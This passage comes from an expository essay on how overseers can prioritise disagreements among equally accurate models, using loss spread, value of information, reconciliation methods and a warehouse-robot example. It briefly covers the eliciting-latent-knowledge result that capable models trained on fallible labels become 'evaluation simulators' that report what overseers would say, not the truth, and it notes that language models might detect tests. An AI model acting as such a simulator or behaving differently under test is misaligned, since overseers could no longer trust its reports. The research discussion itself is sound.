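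A pass alone doesn't establish that. The drafters may have meant to allow both kinds of answer, never considered the question, or written a rule so vague that a lenient judge would pass anything. The warehouse company's instructions could be just as unclear. If they require only that robots deliver goods without hitting anyone, a robot passes whether it goes left or right around pillars, and whether it reports sleeping workers or drives past them. The company doesn't care which way robots go around the pillars, but it hasn't decided what they should do about sleeping workers.

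In the self-defence case, the difference between safety advice and a bare refusal would matter even if OpenAI had deliberately permitted both. Indifference is legitimate only if the people affected also find the answers equally acceptable, and someone in danger is better off with the advice.

For other cases, the drafters could mark in the specification which choices are open on purpose ("either side of a pillar will do") and which are not yet settled ("ask before reporting anyone"). When models disagreed, an overseer could then ignore disagreements about open choices and send unsettled ones back to the drafters. If a choice had neither mark, the drafters had probably not thought of it.

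### Measuring how far readers of a rule disagree

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measure the ambiguity of a rule directly. They imagine a panel of "reasonable interpreters" who each judge whether a conversation complies with it. An interpreter counts as reasonable if their reading relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical justification, and is free of contradictions. The measure is

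D(s) = − (the sum over verdicts y of P(y) × log₂ P(y))

where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y in scenario s. With 12 interpreters and two possible verdicts, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split evenly.

To simulate the panel, the researchers instructed a language model to follow each of 12 strategies adapted from the way American courts read statutes. One strategy is to keep narrowly to the text, and another is to read the rule broadly in light of its purpose. In a separate test, five different models judged real conversations by 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution, without any instructions on how to read them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. Telling all five models to use the same strategy usually reduced the disagreement, but the strategies that helped varied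 by rule.

He and colleagues also rewrote ambiguous rules automatically. In each round, a language model saw a few conversations that had split the panel and proposed ten new wordings. The program kept the wording with the lowest average D on a separate set of conversations, and stopped when a round brought almost no improvement. A second method used reinforcement learning to train a model to write revisions, rewarding both agreement and closeness to the original text. These are some of the best revisions, with the average D on 5,000 new conversations:

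| Original rule: "Your response must ..." | D | Revised rule: "Your response must ..." | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity | 0.033 |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty (shortened) | 0.265 | not promote or condone them (shortened) | 0.027 |

The second revision probably works because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A strict reader could say that a soup recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but no reader would say that it promotes torture. Most of the seven people who checked these revisions found no substantial change in meaning. But a duty to oppose cruelty is stronger than a duty not to promote it, and the two would require different answers from the model if a user asked its opinion of a cruel practice.

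The method favors wordings that readers agree on, but readers can agree on the wrong rule. "Stop for yellow vests" leaves much less room for argument than "Stop for people", which readers might dispute when a driver is inside a forklift or a foot is sticking out from behind a rack. An automatic search for the least disputed wording could therefore replace the company's intention with the same shortcut that model B learned. Lower entropy doesn't guarantee a match with what the rule's author meant, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The company would have to approve each new wording, ideally after seeing cases where the old and new versions differ.

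### Using the reasons behind a dispute

When moderators disagree, the people running a forum need to know whether to clarify its policy or give the moderators more context. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) tested whether the reasons given for a decision can help identify the cases that people find contentious. They gave five copies of one language model different priorities, such as preventing harm, protecting free expression or following the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. A program measured how similar the explanations were by converting them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The copies counted as agreeing if at least four of the five reached the same verdict.

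The researchers compared the results for 1,000 posts with how much human annotators had disagreed when rating the same posts for hate speech:

| Explanations | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |

People disagreed most about posts on which the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. One such post accused an unnamed group of destroying everything "we built". The copies noticed the same features, including the degrading language and the political context. The copies concerned with harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those concerned with free expression and the law voted to keep it. More facts might not settle such a dispute, but the forum's owner could settle it by deciding which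 value comes first. Agreement was most reassuring when the copies had reached it for different reasons, though the comparison group had only 41 posts.

The researchers used the four categories to pick out the quarter of posts that divided people most, and this gave an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.59. The score was 0.50 when they used only how evenly the copies had voted. The four categories lost their advantage when all five copies had the same instructions.

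However, the gap between 0.81 and 0.73 is modest, and people may disagree because they hold different values, lack context or rate carelessly. Their explanations may also be rationalisations that didn't influence the verdict. Wawer and Chudziak therefore present the method as a way to choose cases for human review, not as a diagnosis of conflicting values. The method would be a useful first filter for the forum. Fewer than four copies agreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, which is too many posts to send to the owner, but 127 might be manageable.

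### When the person answering is wrong

Every question takes someone's time, and how many are worth asking depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. Even with unlimited time, asking would not be enough if the people who answer can make mistakes. The result by Friedl and colleagues on code labelled by a human engineer belongs to a wider problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it internally represents about facts that its developers can't observe.

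Friedl and colleagues call a model an evaluation simulator if it outputs the label a person would give instead of the true one. In the code example every label was right, so an honest model and a simulator both fitted the data, and training could return either. They also prove that if the person makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, a simulator fits the labels better than an honest model does, so every fully capable model is a simulator. More labels from the same person would not help in either case.

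The theorems concern training that depends only on the model's behaviour, so they don't rule out methods that use its internals. When all the labels are right, a procedure with a strong enough bias towards honesty could also avoid the simulator. The theorems also assume that the model and its developers represent the world with the same variables. If the variables differ, even defining an honest answer becomes harder.

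Suppose the warehouse robot has a laser scanner, but the supervisor who answers its questions sees only the camera picture. In training, every person was in full view, so "stop for people" and "stop for people the supervisor can see" both fit all the answers. One day the scanner detects someone crouching behind a rack, out of the camera's view. The two rules disagree, so a KWIK robot asks, as it should. The supervisor looks at the screen and replies that the aisle is clear. The robot then deletes "stop for people" from its list, because that rule contradicts the supervisor's answer, and drives on. The supervisor could have answered correctly only by walking over and looking behind the rack.

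## Weighing disagreements by their consequences

A supervisor needs a few minutes to walk over and look behind a rack. The check is worth making if someone may be crouching there, but not if the only thing to settle is which side of a pillar the robot should pass. A supervisor who can't investigate every disagreement needs to know how serious the consequences of each could be.

### Loss spread

Let c(b, x) be the cost of behaviour b on input x. For a Rashomon set R, the loss spread on x is

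S(x) = max over h in R of c(h(x), x) − min over h in R of c(h(x), x)

This is the difference in cost between the worst and the best behaviour that the equally good models show on that input. Suppose the warehouse company counts passing a pillar on either side as costing 0 and failing to stop for a person as costing 1,000. For models A, B and C, the 10,000 encounters in the second warehouse then give these totals:

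| Disagreement | Encounters | Loss spread per encounter | Total loss spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the pillar | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| People without vests | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The models disagree about pillars 400 times as often as they disagree about people, but people rank higher when the disagreements are ranked by loss spread. These figures treat each robot separately, so a company whose fleet runs a mix of models would also have to estimate the losses from combinations of models.

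The loss spread is zero when all the models share the same shortcut, so a spread of zero doesn't mean that they are safe. The overseer can guard against this by adding a simple cautious behaviour, such as stopping, to the list of candidates. The spread in front of a person without a vest would then be 1,000 even if no trained robot stopped. The drawback is a small spread wherever stopping only wastes time.

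### What an answer is worth

Loss spread measures how much is at stake, but the company also needs to know how much to pay for an answer. Decision theorists call this the value of information, an idea that the engineer Ronald Howard set out in 1966. If a is an action the company could take and θ is a fact it doesn't know, then

value of information = min over a of E[cost(a, θ)] − E[ min over a of cost(a, θ) ]

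E averages over the possible values of θ. The first term is the expected cost if the company has to act now, and the second is the expected cost if it learns θ before acting.

Suppose the company owns one robot running model A and one running model B, and can't tell which is which. Whichever it deploys has a 50% chance of costing it 10,000, so the expected cost is 5,000. If it knew which was which, it would deploy A at no cost. Settling the vest question is therefore worth up to 5,000. If the robots ran A and C instead, the cost would be zero either way, so settling the pillar question would be worth nothing.

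Only a perfect answer is worth the full 5,000. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the value of perfect information from the value of the data a particular study would produce. Suppose the overseer puts a dummy without a vest in front of one robot. Model A always stops, but model B stops 20% of the time by accident. If the robot drives on, it must be running B, so the company deploys A. If it stops, the company deploys the model it is running, which still has a one in six chance of being B. The test lowers the expected cost from 5,000 to 1,000, so it is worth 4,000.

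Information has value only if it could change a decision. Using a simple model of air pollution, Jackson and colleagues estimate that halving fine-particle emissions from transport in their example would prevent between 118 and 806 strokes a year. A policymaker who would act to prevent 100 strokes has little reason to pay for a better estimate, but one who would act only to prevent 400 might. Similarly, if the company could lend a vest to every visitor for 300, telling A from B would be worth only 300, because the company could avoid any larger loss by lending the vests.

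Sadatsafavi, Lee and Gustafson (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling*, applied the idea to models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. They supposed that doctors give stronger treatment to patients whose risk is above 2%. That threshold implies that a correct alarm does 49 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. At a threshold z, a model's net benefit is

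net benefit = share of correct alarms − share of false alarms × z/(1 − z)

They fitted a model to 1,000 patients, then refitted it to many random redraws of the same data and treated each refitted model as a possible correct model. The proposed model added 0.0006 to the net benefit, while the correct model would have added 0.0011. Not knowing the correct model therefore reduced the net benefit by 0.0005, equivalent to missing one correct alarm per 2,000 patients.

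They repeated the calculation for other thresholds, so a hospital that weighs the two errors differently can look up its own figure. In this example, the uncertainty stopped mattering only at unrealistic thresholds above 85%. But resampling the same patients shows only how much the model could vary within that population, so it would not reveal a shortcut that works for all of those patients.

### Agreeing on the wrong treatment

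Roth and colleagues' method for reconciling two models corrects their predicted probabilities until they nearly agree. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, proved that these corrections can lead to worse decisions. In a numerical version of their construction, half of a hospital's patients are healthy and half are ill, and the hospital treats anyone whose predicted probability of illness is above 50%.

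| Patients | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40% | 60% |
| Ill | 20% | 40% |

The first model leads the hospital to treat nobody, which is wrong for half the patients. The second leads it to treat only the healthy ones, which is wrong for everyone. But the second model has a slightly lower squared error (0.36 against 0.40), and its average prediction of 50% matches the true rate of illness. Reconciliation therefore adds 20 points to all of the first model's predictions. The two models then make identical predictions, which lead to the wrong decision for every patient.

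Du and colleagues' own method, ReDCal, starts from the decisions:

1. It finds a group of cases for which the two models recommend different actions and at least one model predicts a difference in cost above a set margin.
2. It compares the predicted difference with the one in the data and corrects the model that is further off.
3. It adjusts that model again, so that its predictions are accurate on average among the cases for which it recommends each action.
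4. It repeats these steps until every such group is smaller than a chosen share of the population.

They proved that each correction lowers the squared error and raises the loss from decisions by at most a small amount that the developer can set. They tested the method on two image classifiers, with randomly generated losses for ten possible actions, and on two networks that diagnose skin lesions, where the decision was whether to treat. In both tests, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions more than ordinary reconciliation did, but reduced the squared error less. Haghighat and colleagues object that the method generally introduces additional bias, which seems inconsistent with the proof that its squared error falls.

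The method requires the possible cost functions in advance and data from the distribution where the models will be used. It would also leave model B uncorrected in the second warehouse, as ordinary reconciliation would, if it used the experiments' 1% limit on group size. The margin in step 1 accounts for cost, but the rule in step 4 counts only cases. Multiplying a group's share by its cost per case would put the ten people back on the list.

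### Many models, few outcomes

Some disagreements between models disappear before they affect anyone. A hospital programme with 250 places, for example, might admit the same patients under two models that give them different scores. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, therefore compare the selections that models lead to. When n people compete for k places, n′ of them qualify, and a selection includes k′ who qualify, the number of selections that do equally well is

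C(n′, k′) × C(n − n′, k − k′)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If ten people compete for five places, six of them qualify, and four of the five chosen qualify, there are 15 × 4 = 60 equally good selections. With 100 people, there can be more than 10¹⁹.

Jain and colleagues trained models on a semi-synthetic version of real hospital records to predict which patients would have several chronic illnesses in the following year. They used four methods to generate models that were nearly equally good, and repeatedly drew 1,000 patients to compete for places. In one setting, 32% of patients qualified and there were 250 places. Shuffling the training data gave an average of 959 good models but only 75 different selections of patients. Training on different random samples of the data gave 997 models and 997 selections.

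Even the varied selections mostly included the same patients. Two selections from the same method gave a patient the same result at least 95% of the time, compared with 80% for two selections drawn at random from all the equally good ones. Depending on the method, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were not chosen by any model.

The loss spread between equally good selections is zero by the hospital's measure. A qualified patient whom every model passes over has a great deal at stake, but no measure of disagreement would flag the case, because the models agree about that patient. A cost function that represents patients would flag it if the overseer also considered selections that no model produced.

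Jain and colleagues also tried giving three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and drawing the rest by weighted lottery from those who came next. The share of chosen patients who qualified fell by only about 1%. But their measure counts all qualified patients equally, so two selections could count as equally good even if one included much sicker people.

### One decision for every model

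An overseer doesn't have to settle a disagreement if some action would be acceptable whichever model is right. Bonasera and Pisinger (2026), in *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization*, search for such actions. Their method chooses an action whose expected cost stays below a target under every decision tree in the Rashomon set, while making the set's tolerance as large as possible.

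They tested it on orders of chicken for a restaurant in Stuttgart, where each unit short cost 3 and each unit left over cost 1. A tree forecasts demand from the past days that it groups with the day in question, so different trees can suggest different orders. Over 153 test days, the results were:

| | Best order for the single best tree | Order that allows for other good trees |
|---|---|---|
| Average order | 34.9 | 36.9 |
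| Average daily cost | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Average cost on the worst 10% of days | 55.9 | 51.3 |
| Days when chicken ran out | 28.8% | 21.6% |

The difference in average daily cost was not statistically significant, so the main benefit was on the worst days. On the first test day, raising the order from 32 to about 36 kept the cost within the target for many more trees, but once the tolerance passed a certain point, no single order was acceptable under all of them.

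In the warehouse, the equivalent policy is for every robot to stop whenever any good model would stop. This would protect the ten people even if nobody found out which robot ran model B. But if one of a hundred robots had learned to stop for shadows, all of them would do so.

### When the costs are wrong

Every calculation so far depends on costs that someone supplied. The overseer needs those costs most on unfamiliar inputs, where they are hardest to judge. If the company had worked out its costs in the first building, it might have written "hitting someone in a vest" when it meant "hitting someone". The loss spread for the ten people would then be zero. Learned cost functions have the same weakness. The reward models discussed earlier agreed on familiar answers but diverged on new ones.

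Costs can also change after the overseer has decided that a difference doesn't matter. Xu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Identification in Predict-Then-Optimize Learning*, study models trained for the quality of the decisions they lead to. In one of their examples, a system chooses a quantity between −½ and ½ to minimize its total cost, and the true cost per unit is between 1 and 2. Predictions of 1.5 and 100 both lead to the correct choice, −½, and the training method rates them equally. If a subsidy of 10 per unit is then introduced, the predicted costs become −8.5 and 90, and the two models make opposite choices. Xu and colleagues don't prove that more accurate predictions generally lead to better decisions after such a change, but the example shows that "no difference in cost" holds only for the costs the overseer used.

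A cautious overseer could call a disagreement harmless only if no plausible cost function separates the behaviours. In other words, the loss spread must be zero, or below a small tolerance, under every plausible cost function. This protects against a single mistaken cost, but it produces more alarms. In an invented example, the overseer adds two possibilities to the company's own costs and spends two minutes on each flagged encounter:

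| Costs that the overseer considers plausible | Encounters flagged | Time to review them |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 10 | 20 minutes |
| Also 500 for passing on the right at 40 pillars beside a loading dock | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Also 1 for passing on the right at any pillar, because workers expect robots on the left | 4,010 | 134 hours |

The last row is the list the overseer started with. If every imaginable cost function counted as plausible, the cautious rule would flag every difference in behaviour and be no better than counting disagreements. A tolerance of 10 per encounter would bring the list back to 50, but 4,000 losses of 1 together equal four failures to stop for a person.

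Asking about consequences takes less work than reviewing encounters. If the workers say they don't mind which side the robots use, that one answer is enough to dismiss 3,960 alarms. Someone can settle the other 40 by looking at the loading dock.

The overseer should also calculate the loss spread under each cost function before averaging, because averaging first can make a dangerous gap in the company's knowledge look like indifference. Suppose a stairwell is equally likely to be on the left or right of one pillar, and a fall has a cost of 500. Passing on either side has an expected cost of 250, so the two behaviours look equally good. But the spread is 500 wherever the stairwell is, and finding out which side it is on is worth 250.

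### Inputs too rare to count

Adding up the loss spread over many encounters requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs. Before the move to the second warehouse, the company had only a log from the first building, which contained no people without vests. If a log of n independent encounters contains no example of something, the standard 95% upper limit on its frequency is about 3/n. For 10,000 encounters, that is at most three people, or a loss spread of at most 3,000. This limit applies only to the building that the log came from, and the actual loss spread in the second warehouse was 10,000.

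Jackson and colleagues' methods require a probability distribution for every unknown, and the company has no good basis for one. It can instead work out how common the input would have to be for a test to pay for itself. If A and B are equally likely, a perfect test saves an average of 500 for each person without a vest whom the robot will meet. A test that costs 50 is therefore worthwhile if the robot will meet at least 0.1 such people in its working life. Most people at the company could probably say whether the true number is above 0.1, even though none of them could say what it is.

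This is less helpful for extreme harms. If an accident would cost a billion and its frequency could be anywhere from one in a trillion encounters to one in a million, the expected cost per encounter is between 0.001 and 1,000, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess about frequency. Ranking inputs by their loss spread per encounter avoids the guess but fills the top of the list with far-fetched disasters. A reasonable compromise is to rank by loss spread but include an input only if someone can explain how the model might encounter it. That still misses dangers nobody has imagined, and the frequencies can change if later training pushes a model towards inputs that its reward scores too highly.

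### A procedure for an overseer

This procedure is a synthesis and doesn't come from any one paper. Researchers have tested several of its parts, but not the whole.

1. Merge behaviours that have the same consequences, and add a cautious behaviour to the list.
2. Estimate the loss spread under several cost functions, including at least one for the people affected, and keep the results separate.
3. Where the spread is large under any of them, run a test if the doubt is about what the model does, and ask someone if the doubt is about what it should do. Stop when the next answer would cost more than it is worth.
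4. Record undecided cases as undecided, with the cost functions that conflict.

In the second warehouse, only the pillar question and the vest question remain after the first step. The vest question gets a high priority in the second step, and a test with a dummy shows which robots stop. Asking the workers one question and visiting the loading dock are enough to settle the pillar question.

The fourth step matters for the robot that finds a sleeping worker. Suppose a cost function based on safety assigns a cost of 200 to driving past, and one based on privacy assigns 200 to reporting the worker. Averaging them gives both behaviours a cost of 100, just as both sides of a pillar have equal costs. Keeping the two results separate shows that the manager still has a decision to make.

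How practical each step is depends on the kind of model:

| Step | Small models | Language models | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge equivalent behaviours | Exact for some model classes | Approximate, by meaning | Exact in small environments |
| Estimate loss spread | Practical where costs are known | Rough | Usually needs a simulator |
| Test or ask | Practical | Practical, unless the model detects the test | Safest in a simulator |
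| Record undecided cases | Practical | Practical | Practical, with an interim rule |

Merging can greatly reduce the work for small models. In one of Bonasera and Pisinger's experiments, about 1.2 million trees produced only 6,215 different groups of past observations, and their algorithm needed to examine about three of them to find the best decision. But when trees had up to four levels and the data had four features, the algorithm reached its memory limit in every run with 150 or more observations. The restaurant study also used later days at the same restaurant, so it is not evidence that the method works when the costs or the setting change.

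With language models, even collecting the candidates is difficult. Ganesh and colleagues point out that training enough copies of a large model to measure their differences can be too expensive. Grouping answers by meaning helps with the first step, but two answers with different meanings may have the same consequences, and an omitted warning may matter more than a change of subject. An overseer could ask another model to estimate how bad the consequences would be, though that model may itself have learned to misjudge them. We still need a study that estimates loss spread for a language model's answers and then checks whether the answers with the highest estimates cause the most harm in use.

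The harm from an agent's choices can build up over many steps, so the overseer has to compare whole sequences of actions. Turning right at a pillar does no harm at the time but may lead to a loading dock a minute later. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes agents that learned by imitating the same expert. Formal verification showed that they behaved identically in their environment, although they differed internally. Ensembles of these agents could still outperform single agents when conditions changed, so the agents must no longer have all acted alike. An overseer who merges agents after such a check therefore has to repeat it in each new environment. For larger agents, there is no reliable way to estimate the harm from long sequences that nobody has seen.

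Recording undecided cases needs no new technique, but nobody seems to have tested whether developers who keep such a record make better decisions. A record also doesn't settle what an agent should do until a case is decided. The robot will pass the sleeping worker tonight whether or not the manager has decided, so the manager has to choose an interim rule and label it as temporary.
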